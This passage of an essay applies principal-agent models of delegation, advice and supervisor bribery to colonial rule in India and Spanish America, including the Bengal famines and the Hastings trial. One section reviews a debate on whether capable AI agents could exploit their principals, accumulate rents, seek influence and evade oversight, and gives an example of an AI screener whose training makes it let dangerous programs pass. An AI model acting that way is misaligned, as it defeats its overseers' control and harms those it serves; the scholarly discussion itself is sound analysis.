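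Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information the expert conveys in equilibrium, when neither side could gain by changing its behaviour while the other's stays the same. In every equilibrium, the expert in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

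In the canal example, suppose the officer says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some value a. After "low", t is a/2 on average, so the treasury charges a/2 + c. After "high", it charges (1 + a)/2 + c. The officer will respect the dividing line only if a village exactly on it leaves him indifferent between the two words, so a must lie halfway between the two charges. Solving for a gives

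a = 1/2 + 2c.

At c = 0.1 the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.7, and the treasury charges 45 rupees after "low" and 95 after "high". Its loss is 0.031, which is better than guessing but worse than the 0.01 it would lose by letting the officer decide. At c = 0.2 the line is at 0.9, so the officer says "low" about nine villages in ten. At c = 0.25 the line reaches 1, so he calls every village "low" and his report carries no information. Reports with three or more intervals stop working once c reaches 1/12.

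So advice is already useless by the time the treasury stops delegating at 0.29. The officer cannot help the villagers by arguing for them instead, because the treasury knows that his good intentions towards them would lead him to understate the charge, and so it ignores him.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, made this comparison in a more general model and showed that a principal would rather hand control to a better-informed agent than ask it for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the canal example, the limit of 0.29 is the standard deviation of t, a common measure of uncertainty.

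A better-informed centre can therefore be worse for the affected people. Suppose a map shows the treasury that t lies between 0.25 and 0.75. This halves its uncertainty, so it now delegates only if c is below about 0.14. If c is 0.2, the treasury would have delegated without the map and the villagers would have lost nothing, but with the map it decides for itself and they lose about 0.06.

### Proof, limits and vetoes

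The officer's advice fails because he can say anything. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models of this kind with an older group in which experts can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose the officer has a survey book that he cannot forge. The treasury can treat any refusal to show it as a sign that t is 1, so he does better by always showing it. The treasury then charges exactly t + c and loses nothing. This removes the harm caused by the treasury's ignorance, but the villagers still lose c² because the treasury's interests differ from theirs.

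The treasury could also let the officer decide within limits. Its best rule is to let him choose any charge of at least 2c. At c = 0.3 the minimum is 60 rupees, and he charges 60 to villages that should pay less.

| Arrangement | Treasury's loss at c = 0.1 | Villagers' loss at c = 0.1 | Treasury's loss at c = 0.3 | Villagers' loss at c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides freely | 0.010 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
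| Officer decides above a minimum of 2c | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| Treasury decides after seeing proof | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Treasury decides after unproven advice | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.173 |
| Treasury decides alone | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.173 |

The minimum charge leaves the villagers slightly worse off when the treasury's interest is close to theirs. When the interests are further apart, the minimum helps the villagers considerably, because the treasury would otherwise give the officer no power. With this rule, the treasury keeps delegating some power until c reaches 0.5. The sudden jump at 0.29 therefore depends on an all-or-nothing choice, which real governments rarely face.

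A veto is another kind of limit, and Mill wanted the home government to keep one. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this. In its model, the agent sometimes has poor projects that he would carry out if nobody could stop him. If such projects are common enough and the threat of a veto makes him drop them, the principal does better with a veto at any level of conflict where delegation is feasible. Which result applies depends on whether the main danger is a bad proposal or a distorted one.

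All the figures for delegation assume that the treasury can't overrule the officer. Once he has charged a village 40 rupees, the treasury knows that t is 0.4 and would gain by raising the charge to 50. An officer who expected this would disguise what he knew, and his decisions would be worth no more than advice. An AI company that promises to follow an evaluator's verdict on a release has a similar incentive to break its promise once it has seen the verdict. A centre that can easily remove or overrule the overseer has not really delegated, even if it has formally given him the final decision.

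### When the overseer errs, and who chooses him

Real officers make mistakes. Suppose the officer's best estimate of t misses by a random amount with variance s². If he decides, the villagers lose s² and the treasury loses c² + s². The treasury therefore delegates only if

c² + s² < 1/12.

The officer keeps his authority only if his ignorance and the treasury's own interest together stay below a fixed limit. If c is 0.25, the treasury's interest alone accounts for three quarters of that limit, so the officer's typical error must be below about 14 rupees. If his typical error is 15 rupees, the treasury takes over. Its own loss barely falls, from 0.085 to 0.083, but the villagers' loss rises from about 0.02 to about 0.15.

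The villagers are better off with the officer whenever s² is below 1/12 + c², but the treasury wants him only when s² is below 1/12 − c². As the centre's aims move further from the villagers', they should be willing to accept more mistakes from him, while the centre will accept fewer. Evidence that colonial officials were badly informed is therefore not enough to tell us whether people would have been better off with the ministry deciding, because we also need to know what the ministry knew and wanted.

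The centre also chooses the overseer, and it can choose one who does not want exactly t. Suppose the officer wants t + b, where b is how far he leans towards the treasury. If he must get either full power or none, then at c = 0.3 an officer with no lean gets none. An officer who leans by two rupees gets full power, because the treasury then loses 0.078, just less than it would lose by guessing. The villagers lose almost nothing, so this slightly disloyal officer serves them far better than a perfectly loyal one who has no power.

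Dessein also found cases in which the principal does best by giving control to an intermediary whose aims lie between its own and the expert's. The 2000 version of *Authority and Communication in Organizations* explains that this limits the principal's loss of control while preserving enough communication. Mill's permanent body would have been such an intermediary between the ministry and the district officers, though he recommended it for other reasons.

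But a treasury with a free choice would pick an officer who leans by the full 30 rupees. The villagers would then lose 0.09, about half of what they would lose if the treasury guessed t and the same as if it knew t. Selecting an expert who agrees with the centre therefore removes only the loss caused by the centre's ignorance. Mill favoured examinations partly because they kept ministers from choosing their friends. Examinations could help here if they also kept ministers from choosing officers who agree with them.

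So far the officer has known t, or estimated it, without effort. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) studies a delegate who must first work to learn the facts. A lazy officer could skip the survey and charge every village 50 rupees, which is a reasonable guess. The principal's best rule in this model caps high decisions and also forbids those close to what the agent would choose before learning anything. In the canal example, a ban on charges near 50 would leave the officer worse off if he skipped the survey. Under certain conditions on how much effort learning takes, the principal also prefers a slightly biased delegate to an unbiased one. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a theory of policy advice, likewise finds a tension between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect, so a centre that appoints the ablest expert may not get the best advice.

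### What it costs to make a supervisor speak

The officer with the canal has, or at least hopes to have, the power to decide. A supervisor who only reports has a different weakness, because someone can pay him to stay silent. Tirole's 1986 model centers on this problem.

In the model, an agent produces something for a principal, who sees the output but not how productive the agent is. A productive agent can therefore work less and blame poor conditions. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the agent's productivity, which he can hide but not forge. A productive agent gains if the supervisor hides the proof, and will share that gain with him. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the supervisor at least as much for revealing the proof as the agent would pay him for hiding it.

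For example, suppose a landholder says his soil is poor, and proof that it is rich would let the treasury collect another 100 rupees from him. He would pay the officer up to 100 to withhold it. The officer would have to hide a bribe and might lose his post, so each rupee of a bribe is worth only 0.6 rupees to him. If the treasury offers him 50 for the proof, the landholder can offer 90, which is worth 54 to the officer, so the officer stays silent. If the treasury offers slightly more than 60, the landholder won't be willing to outbid it, so the treasury gets the proof and keeps nearly 40 of the extra 100 rupees.

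Paying a supervisor according to what he finds has drawbacks even when the treasury wants the truth. In Tirole's model, the supervisor dislikes risk, so he wants extra money to accept pay that depends on what he happens to find. The principal can reduce the bribe the agent would offer for silence by leaving the agent less to gain from it, but this also weakens the agent's reason to work hard.

An agent can also pay the supervisor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added this possibility and found that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. A bribed supervisor is harder to tell from an unlucky one where monitoring is expensive and usually finds nothing. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues for a remedy other than higher pay: giving middle managers more discretion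 can prevent them from colluding with the workers below them when information is unequal.

These remedies all assume that the principal wants to hear the truth. In the earlier village example, cutting the rent from 500 rupees to 400 would save the cultivators 100 and cost the landholder and the treasury 50 each. If the officer found proof that the higher rent was unfair, the landholder would pay him up to 50 to stay silent. At the same discount as before, that bribe is worth 30 to the officer, so a reward of just over 30 would keep him honest. But the treasury would lose 50 in rent on top of paying the reward, so it has no financial reason to offer one.

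The treasury would rather pay nothing, and it might even reward the officer for staying silent. Unlike the landholder, it would not have to hide the reward, since a promotion or a posting to a cooler district looks like ordinary management. It could also cut his travel allowance so that he never visits the village. The cultivators have 100 rupees at stake, enough to outbid the landholder and the treasury together, but they have no way to reward the officer and may not know that the proof exists.

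Tirole's rule therefore protects the affected people only to the extent that whoever pays the supervisor shares their goals. An AI company is in the treasury's position when it hires an evaluator to look for reasons to delay its own product. Field experiments have tested what happens when someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor.

### The dispute over applying these models to AI

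In the canal and landholder examples, everyone reasons perfectly, and the parties differ only in what they know and want. Many people who worry about AI also fear a difference in ability. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that agency theory gives little support to this fear.

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, feared that humans would gradually lose control as AI systems made it easy to pursue measurable goals, such as profit or few complaints, until these goals no longer matched what people wanted. Some systems might also come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this was a claim about agents failing their principals, which economists had studied at length. They had found that agents cause more trouble when they can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisier and when agents can easily coordinate.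 But, he wrote, "this literature has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Most of the models assume agents who reason perfectly, yet these agents earn only modest rents, which are the extra gains they get from what the principal cannot see. He doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would on average be worse off with abler ministers, and thought that anyone who believed AI was different had to show why.

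Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He cited the young Edward V of England, whose protector, Richard III, deposed and probably killed him, and Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, a ten-year-old king whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom courts and rivals can punish. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions that can also detect and punish abuses by powerful AI systems, which Armstrong did not think people could count on.

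A commenter pointed out that a list of deposed children proves little by itself, since advisers have deposed many adult rulers too. If children lost their thrones no more often than adults, that would be some evidence that a gap in ability does not make betrayal more likely. Nobody in the exchange supplied the figures, but Armstrong's point about institutions does not depend on them. In Tirole's model, the principal can always pay or withhold the promised reward, and no agent can seize the treasury.

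In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature and consulted several contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. This weakens Hanson's claim considerably, because a literature that hardly ever models a gap in ability can't show that such a gap is harmless. They also pointed out that almost all the models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. People often fear that advanced AI will do something nobody had thought of, and a model that rules this out can't show how likely it is.

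Carlier and Davidson did not think economics supported Christiano either. His scenario needs only ordinary rents, which AI systems could accumulate and later use to gain influence. The models measure the size of the rents, but not what agents later do with them. Carlier and Davidson also found the results sensitive to small changes in the assumptions, which makes it risky to apply them to a new setting. Hanson replied that critics can make this complaint about any theory. He has a point, but someone who uses the models to reassure people about AI still has to show that the models' assumptions hold for AI.

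Even in ordinary theory, a more skilled agent can do more harm. Suppose an AI system screens 30 suspicious programs, of which 27 are dangerous. The owner wants to block every program that is more likely dangerous than not, but the developers trained the system to avoid delays, so it blocks a program only if the chance of danger is at least 80%. A crude system can't tell the programs apart, so it gives each a 90% chance of being dangerous and blocks all 30, including the three harmless ones. A better system identifies 20 as certainly dangerous and gives each of the other ten a 70% chance. It lets those ten through, and seven of them are dangerous. A perfect system would block exactly the 27 dangerous programs. In this example, greater skill first hurts the owner and then helps, so there is no general rule about whether smarter agents are worse.

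Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on economics and the law of agency to argue that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might also not be effective for AI agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and act at great speed and scale. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable or when the agent should ask permission, and a user who checked every step would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. Tirole's remedy rewards a supervisor for proof, so it is little help when no supervisor can understand the evidence.

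### What the models leave out

In the canal example, the treasury does not know t, but it knows that a single number describes the villagers' needs and what range that number lies in. The officer knows exactly how much more the treasury wants. Colonial governments, by contrast, often did not know which facts mattered. The example does not include a customary claim on the village grain store even as an unknown, so no result about the value of advice can show what happens when officials abolish such a claim without realising it. An AI evaluator has the same difficulty with a kind of failure that nobody has thought to test for.

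In these models, the parties also meet only once and care only about the outcome. An officer who expects to serve for thirty years may build a reputation that makes his advice believable, even where a single report would be worthless. He may also refuse a bribe because he would be ashamed to take it, as Arrow's account of professional ethics suggests. Reputation and shame would both make the overseer more useful than the figures imply. But long service could also make collusion easier, because an officer and a landholder who deal with each other every year can learn whether to trust each other.

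The most important omission is that the affected people suffer a loss in the examples above but cannot act. Suppose the villagers know t from their own harvests and can take any excessive charge to an independent court, which reduces it to t once they show their accounts. The treasury can no longer collect its margin, so c stops mattering to them, and they are safe from overcharging even if the officer is lazy or corrupt. They would still need the officer, or someone like him, to keep the charge high enough to maintain the canal. The court's protection also depends on the villagers knowing what they need and being able to prove it.

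## British India: the Company, its supervisors and the civil service

The East India Company, a trading firm, defeated the Mughal emperor's forces in 1764. In 1765 he granted it the right to collect taxes from the roughly thirty million people of Bengal and Bihar. Over the next 180 years Britain tried to make its officials in India behave through high salaries, a supervisory board, a trial before Parliament and recruitment by examination. Famine is a harsh but useful measure of how well these remedies served Indians, because officials themselves eventually accepted a duty to keep people alive.

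### Merchants who collected taxes

The Company paid a junior clerk £5 a year and expected him to live by trading on his own account. After its victory at Plassey in 1757, its employees claimed that their private goods were exempt from internal tolls. The emperor had meant this exemption for the Company's exports, and claiming it let the employees undersell Indian merchants, who had to pay the tolls. A House of Commons committee later counted more than £2 million in presents that Company men had taken in Bengal between 1757 and 1765. The directors in London forbade presents, but a letter took about six months to reach Calcutta, and the men who received it were often taking presents themselves.

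The rains failed in Bengal in 1769. The Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal* (1945) repeats the old estimate that ten million people, a third of the population, died in the famine of 1769–70. Nobody took a census before or after the famine, and other estimates go as low as one million.

Company officials knew little about harvests. Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?*, notes that the Company's printed correspondence on this famine would not fill a hundred pages, compared with more than 5,000 for the famine of 1896–97. But officials knew exactly how much tax they were collecting. W. W. Hunter, a civil servant who studied the records a century later, found that the Company had waived less than 5% of the land tax in the famine year and added 10% for the next. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that the revenue of 1771 had exceeded that of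 1768, and admitted that collectors had kept it up by force. Drèze (1988), in *Famine Prevention in India*, quotes a later official inquiry, which found the Bengal government's letters compassionate in tone but "busied rather with its fiscal results". Better crop reports might have warned the Company earlier, but they would not have made it give up the tax.

### Rules from London

By 1772 the Company could not pay its debts and asked the government for a loan. Parliament attached conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general, a council of four that could outvote him, and a Supreme Court in Calcutta. The act paid the governor-general £25,000 a year and forbade him to trade or accept presents. Paying an official enough to make bribes less tempting is close to the remedy in Tirole's model. The act also required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India.

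Three of the four councillors came from England, and they began investigating Hastings, the first governor-general. In March 1775 Nandakumar, a former revenue official and an old enemy of Hastings, told the council that Hastings had taken bribes. Within weeks Nandakumar was in jail, accused of forging a document in an unrelated private dispute. The Supreme Court tried him under an English law that made forgery a capital crime, which it was not in Bengal, and he was hanged in August. No one has proved that Hastings arranged this, but it gave other Indians reason to fear giving evidence against a governor.

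The Board of Control had power over the Company's orders, but it had no inspectors in India and relied on papers written by the Company's own officials. The act of 1784 that created the Board also declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the wish, honour and policy of the nation. Governor-General Wellesley nevertheless conquered or annexed large territories between 1798 and 1805, and London recalled him only when the wars were mostly over and the debts were alarming. London might not hear of a war until six months after it started. It could then punish the general but couldn't give back the province, and the British government had no wish to do so.

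Pay did more than supervision to stop the plunder. Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786, banned private trade by revenue officials and gave each district collector 1,500 rupees a month, plus a commission of about 1% on what he collected. Officials now had a good income to lose, and the open looting of the 1760s did not return. But the commission rewarded collectors for raising more tax, whether or not the cultivators could afford it. Cornwallis also barred Indians from senior posts on the grounds that they were corrupt, although he had found English officials corrupt too and had raised their salaries.

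### The trial of Warren Hastings

Edmund Burke wanted to establish that a ruler in India could be held to account in Britain. In 1787 he persuaded the Commons to impeach Hastings, who had returned to England two years earlier. The trial opened before the House of Lords in February 1788. The main charges were that Hastings had extorted money from the ruler of Benares, helped to seize the treasure of the Begums of Oudh (the mother and grandmother of an allied prince), taken presents and awarded corrupt contracts.

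Burke's side struggled to prove what had happened. The events had taken place up to sixteen years earlier, half a year's voyage away. Most of the English witnesses had served under Hastings and owed their careers to him, and the documents came from his own administration. The Lords insisted on the ordinary courts' rules of evidence. On the judges' advice, they refused to admit the council's examination of Nandakumar, which he could not repeat, because he had not been under oath and Hastings had not been in the room. The people Hastings was supposed to have wronged did not appear in Westminster Hall, while Company officers in India collected testimonials from Indians praising him and sent them to London. Burke could not find out how freely the signatories had signed.

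The hearings took fewer than 150 days, spread over seven years, and the public lost interest. Only 29 peers voted in April 1795. They acquitted Hastings on every charge by large majorities, and the Company gave him a pension.

The acquittal doesn't settle whether Hastings abused his power, and it isn't clear that Burke chose the right man to prosecute. Hastings had gone to India at seventeen, learned Persian and Urdu, and knew far more about Bengal than his accusers did. His defenders could therefore say that ignorant politicians were persecuting an expert who had saved British power in a dangerous war, but that defence didn't address the Begums' grievances. Later governors learned from the trial that they might face ruinous legal costs, which may have restrained a few of them, but Parliament never again impeached an Indian official.

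### Haileybury and the examination

The Company opened a college in 1806 and moved it to Haileybury in Hertfordshire three years later. Boys of about sixteen spent two years there studying law, political economy and Indian languages before they sailed. Thomas Malthus, the economist who had written that famine was nature's last check on a surplus population, taught there for almost thirty years. Haileybury trained the Company's officials, but the directors still chose who could enter, often from families they knew.

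In 1853 Parliament replaced nomination with open competition. The first examination took place in 1855, and Haileybury closed soon afterwards. When the Crown took over in 1858, the officials kept their posts, and the service that became known as the Indian Civil Service grew to about a thousand men. It closely resembled the service Mill had asked for, and its pensions meant that officials had more to lose than to gain from taking bribes. Indians could compete, but the examination was held in London and tested an English education, and by 1870 only a handful had passed.

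### One official in two famines

Most nineteenth-century famines in India began with drought, and people starved because they lost their wages. Suppose a field labourer earns 4 rupees a month and grain for his family costs 3. When the rains fail, the price of grain doubles and he loses his work. Without wages, he could not buy the grain even if the price fell back to 3 rupees. One British officer wrote in 1861 that these were "rather famines of work than of food", and Drèze finds that writers of almost every political view agreed with him, at least until the 1890s.

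In 1866 officials in Orissa, on the east coast, refused for months to import rice because they expected traders to bring it. About a million people died. When drought hit Bihar in 1873, the government was determined not to repeat this. It put Sir Richard Temple, who had trained at Haileybury and had more than 25 years in India, in charge of relief. He bought about 450,000 tons of rice from Burma, sent officers from village to village to find the hungry, and offered work on roads. The rice cost 40 million rupees and other relief 22.5 million, or almost 3 rupees for each of the 21.5 million people in the affected area. Few people in the relief area died, though estimates of deaths in outlying districts and neighbouring princely states range from several hundred thousand to 1.5 million.

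The shortage was milder than Temple had feared, and 100,000 tons of grain were left over. British officials attacked him for extravagance. The government's later Famine Commission complained, in a sentence Drèze quotes, that "life was preserved, but money was spent profusely".

In 1876 the monsoon failed across a much larger area in the south and west. The Viceroy, Lord Lytton, sent Temple to Madras in January 1877 to cut costs. Temple reduced the daily ration for a man doing heavy labour on relief works from about a pound and a half of grain to one pound, plus a little cash. Madras's chief medical officer for public health, William Cornish, protested that nobody could do the work on that ration, and the government raised it after a few months. Estimates of deaths between 1876 and 1878 range from 5.6 million to 9.6 million. Temple became governor of Bombay in 1877.

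A lack of information can explain some of the delay in 1876. Roy describes revenue officers who could visit only a few dozen villages, had no reliable way to measure a crop, and often learned of a famine when emaciated people wandered out of their districts. But it can't explain the ration, because Madras had about a million people on relief by the time Temple arrived, and he had seen three years earlier what generous relief could do.

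Relief was easier in Bihar, which was closer to Burma's rice and had a smaller shortage. Relief at the Bihar rate for the roughly 58 million people affected in 1876–78 would have cost some 170 million rupees, about a third of the government's annual revenue, and Lytton's government would have had to borrow. But soon afterwards it found at least that much for a war in Afghanistan.

Temple had the same training and character in both famines, and more experience in the second. But his instructions had changed, and so had the consequences he had reason to expect if he spent too much. One man's career is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that good officials are enough.

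### How the Famine Codes worked

The Famine Commission reported in 1880 that relief was too complicated to leave to "individual energy and resource". It drafted a model code, and the provinces adopted their own versions over the following years.

In ordinary times, the codes required village and revenue officers to report on rain, crops and prices, and to look for signs of distress such as rising crime or families leaving home. Prices were an imperfect guide to distress. The commission thought that grain reached roughly three times its usual price in a very great scarcity, but in 1861 an officer in Moradabad had seen some of the highest prices in the region while the farming population there suffered comparatively little. Later codes therefore required officers to open small trial works when they suspected distress. If many people came to break stones for a bare subsistence wage, officials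 had good evidence of famine.

The provincial government then declared a famine. It divided the area into circles, each under an officer, and opened large public works, such as roads and canals, where anyone who came could earn a cash wage. Traders were supposed to bring in food once people had money to buy it. People who could not work received free grain or cooked food.

The labour requirement was a clever way to identify who needed relief. No official could check the circumstances of millions of applicants, and the government did not trust its junior staff to draw up honest lists. But a farmer with stored grain will not usually dig a canal all day for a subsistence wage, so most of those who turn up need the money. Officials also tried making people travel a long way for relief or live in a poorhouse, but found that this selected the wrong people, because many Indians would not leave home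 until they were too weak to recover. A later passage of the 1880 report acknowledged that many people in the North-Western Provinces had died in 1877–78 before they would accept help on such terms.

Between 1880 and 1896 the system stopped a series of local crop failures from turning into famines. Then drought struck most of the country in 1896–97 and again in 1899–1900. Estimates of deaths range from 3 to 5 million for the first famine and from 1 to 4.5 million for the second, though the codes were in force for both. Drèze blames the very low wages, which left labourers vulnerable to disease, and the refusal to interfere with the grain trade when India as a whole may have been short of food. Exports continued through 1896–97. The government knew that prices had risen all over India, which had not happened in earlier famines, but its doctrine was that buying grain would drive private traders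 away.

The codes also had a gap that higher wages would not have closed. Declaring a famine obliged the government to spend money, but the same government decided whether to declare one, and a starving village could not force it to.

### Bengal in 1943

That gap mattered most in 1943. Japan had occupied Burma the year before, cutting off its rice. The army was buying food, and officials had removed rice and boats from the Bengal coast in case Japan invaded. A cyclone and crop disease damaged the winter harvest. The Famine Inquiry Commission reported that district officers were warning of famine in early 1943, that deaths rose steeply in two eastern districts in May and June, and that the famine had reached most of rural Bengal by July. Deaths peaked in December. Industrial workers in Calcutta, whose factories supplied the war, had enough food.

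The commission estimated that between one and two million people died. Most later estimates are higher. The demographer Arup Maharatna estimated about 2.1 million deaths, the economist Amartya Sen around 3 million, and the historian Paul Greenough up to 3.8 million.

Officials did not know how much rice there was, but they could see that people were dying. Agencies gave conflicting figures at the time, and historians still argue about them. Sen held that Bengal had nearly enough food and that wartime demand and hoarding priced the poor out of the market. *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (Ó Gráda, 2010) takes its title from the message Bengal's food minister wanted preached in May 1943, that the province had plenty. Ó Gráda thinks that the shortage was real and that the talk of hoarders distracted from it.

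Officials did not invoke the Famine Code. In October Bengal's acting governor, Thomas Rutherford, told the Viceroy that this was because the province did not have the food to give the prescribed ration. Drèze says that officials deliberately ignored the code for political reasons and that this may account for a large part of the deaths. Rutherford's explanation has some force, since a promise of rations is worthless without grain. But the shortage was also the best reason to declare a famine, because a declaration would have recorded how much food Bengal needed from outside and made it awkward for Delhi and London to keep sending less.

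In January the Viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, wrote that he had told Bengal's chief minister to send more rice to Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". The Government of India was slow to organise transfers from provinces with a surplus, and the inquiry blamed it for this, as The Indian Express' *Woodhead Committee* (1945) reported. When Linlithgow and Leo Amery, the minister for India, later asked London for large grain shipments, the War Cabinet agreed to only part of the request. Ships were scarce, and the cabinet gave Bengal little weight against the war in Europe. According to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*, Churchill immediately responded to one of Amery's pleas with a remark about Indians "breeding like rabbits". Relief improved greatly only after Lord Wavell, a soldier who became Viceroy in October, brought in the army.

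### Why the famines became rarer

Roy gives the service more credit than most historians do. Famines killed on a huge scale until 1900 and rarely afterwards, and he dates the lasting fall in mortality to around 1915. India was still a colony then, so he thinks colonial rule cannot explain why famines happened. In his account the state was small, with taxes at about 3% of national income in 1931, and officials knew too little to act in time. They learned more after each disaster, as they built up crop statistics and a weather service and came to see that cholera and malaria killed many people weakened by hunger. Railways also helped. Roy cites a study by Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson, which found that drought almost stopped causing famine in a district once the railway reached it. *Famines in India* (2021) gives part of the credit to better access to water.

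More food is unlikely to explain the change. According to official figures collected by Drèze, grain production per head fell by about a third between the mid-1890s and the decade around the Second World War.

Mike Davis, in *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), treats the famines of the same years as a political crime. He argues that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, brought the droughts, but British policy turned them into mass death. In his account, cultivators had to sell grain to pay taxes in cash, railways carried the grain to whoever could pay more, and Lytton's government limited relief in the name of free trade while India exported wheat to England. In *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel also blame British policy, citing tariffs that damaged Indian industry and a forced drain of food and raw materials. In *Colonialism did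 not cause the Indian famines*, a reply to their earlier work, Roy had argued that British rule mitigated famine.

Roy's strongest evidence concerns the slow start of relief, and Davis's concerns what governments did once they knew of a famine, so the two are largely compatible. Roy's argument from dates is weaker than it looks, because colonial rule changed over time. The government of 1907 had a code, a railway network and the experience of three catastrophes, and could behave differently from Lytton's while remaining just as foreign. The state's poverty was also partly a result of its own choices, since Roy says that it spent a great deal of its revenue on the military. Davis has trouble explaining why a government as indifferent to Indian lives as he describes built a relief system that often worked.

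Sen, who was nine and living in Bengal in 1943, explains government action differently. He argues that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because the government must answer to voters and critics if people starve, and it learns from newspapers what its own officials would rather not report. He contrasts independent India with China, where as many as thirty million people died between 1958 and 1961 while local officials sent in false reports of good harvests. Events in Bengal give his argument some support. In August 1943 the *Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of the dying, and its reports and editorials that autumn helped force the government in Delhi and Parliament to confront the famine.

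Roy objects that famines declined decades before India had full democracy. This weakens the claim that colonial rule caused them, but not Sen's main claim that democracy prevents famine, since Sen does not say that nothing else can. Bengal is harder to reconcile with Sen's claim, because it had an elected provincial government in 1943, whose ministers also gave assurances that there was enough rice. But an election protects the hungry only if they can vote for the people who control the food. Property and education rules kept the vote from most of the labourers who starved, and the people who controlled the ships answered to voters in Britain. Wartime censorship also restricted the press.

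After independence in 1947, India kept relief rules very similar to the colonial famine codes. When a severe drought struck the western state of Maharashtra between 1970 and 1973, the government responded with huge public works, and there was no major famine. Drèze writes that governments had become politically compelled to respond to such threats. He is less impressed by the relief effort in Bihar in 1966–67, and he warns that preventing mass starvation left widespread ordinary hunger, which newspapers rarely report, untouched. Sen makes much the same point.

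### Was Mill right about the Company?

The famine record does not clearly test Mill's prediction that a minister would govern India worse than the Company had. The Company's worst famine happened before Parliament reformed its government of India, and Mill was defending the reformed version. Even so, Drèze describes famines under the Company as frequent and severe, and its relief efforts as half-hearted at best. By the estimates above, the three great famines under the Crown between 1876 and 1900 killed between about 10 and 19 million people. But the droughts were exceptional, the population was larger, and Crown officials counted deaths that would have gone unrecorded under the Company. The Crown also produced the Famine Codes, which had no equivalent under the Company.

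Distant politicians did sometimes act as Mill had feared. In 1943 a cabinet absorbed in other business overrode the minister and the Viceroy who were telling it about Bengal. In 1877, however, the Viceroy's own government pressed for economy, and it had experienced officials to carry it out. British public opinion, which Mill expected to do harm, may occasionally have helped. Drèze lists concern about the administration's image in Britain among the possible reasons the Crown took famine more seriously than the Company had.

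For decades, officials cited Mill's economics, along with Adam Smith's, as a reason not to interfere in the grain trade. Mill had allowed the state to bring in food where private merchants were unlikely to do so, but officials who had studied the same textbooks and sat the same examinations tended to forget this exception. Even officials who were not personally corrupt could share a mistake, and cultivators had no standing to correct it.

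On this evidence Mill's prediction was wrong, or at best unproven. Abolishing the Company changed less than he expected, because the Crown kept the permanent body of officials he favoured and recruited it more carefully than the Company had. The decades after 1858 are therefore a fairer test of his ideas than the Company's rule was. The service became honest, learned a good deal about famine and saved many lives when the government would pay for relief, but its officers mostly carried out their orders when the government refused.

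## Officials appointed to protect indigenous people from settlers

A district officer in India had to collect taxes and keep order as well as look after cultivators. Spain and Britain also appointed officials with the narrower duty of restraining settlers or slave owners to protect the people they exploited. That duty is closer to an AI evaluator's job than tax collection is. It also brought these officials into conflict with the settlers whose influence at home Mill complained about.

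### Spain's New Laws and the revolt in Peru

The Spanish Crown rewarded the conquerors of America with encomiendas, which gave each holder, or encomendero, a right to tribute from certain Indian communities and usually to their labour. In return, encomenderos were supposed to protect the Indians and have them taught Christianity, but they were also the people who gained most from overworking them.

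Bartolomé de las Casas, a priest, gave up his own encomienda in Cuba in 1514, and two years later Spain's regent appointed him Protector of the Indians. He could report and advise, but the friars then governing Hispaniola could ignore him, and he soon returned to Spain to complain. Juan de Zumárraga, the first bishop of Mexico, arrived with the same title in 1528. He learned a good deal about abuses because Indians brought him their grievances. But the judges who governed the colony denied his authority, threatened people who complained to him and intercepted his letters. In 1529 he smuggled a report out with a sailor, and the Crown replaced the judges.

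Charles V issued the New Laws in 1542, after years of lobbying by Las Casas and others. *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* (Internet Modern History Sourcebook) forbids anyone to enslave an Indian for any reason, including rebellion. The high courts had to free existing slaves unless the owner could prove his title, and to appoint trustworthy people, paid out of fines, to bring the slaves' cases. Officials and clergy had to give up their encomiendas at once. Nobody could grant a new one or inherit an old one, so when a holder died his Indians would pay their tribute to the Crown. Charles therefore stood to gain revenue from the reform, which would also stop the conquerors from becoming hereditary lords.

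In Peru, the laws also took Indians away from anyone widely known to be at fault in the recent civil war between two groups of conquerors, and most of the leading Spaniards had fought in it. The first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, arrived in 1544 and insisted on enforcing the laws immediately. Gonzalo Pizarro led the encomenderos in revolt, and his troops killed the viceroy in battle. According to the encyclopedia entry *Pedro de la Gasca*, the rebels seized western South America from Panama south into Chile.

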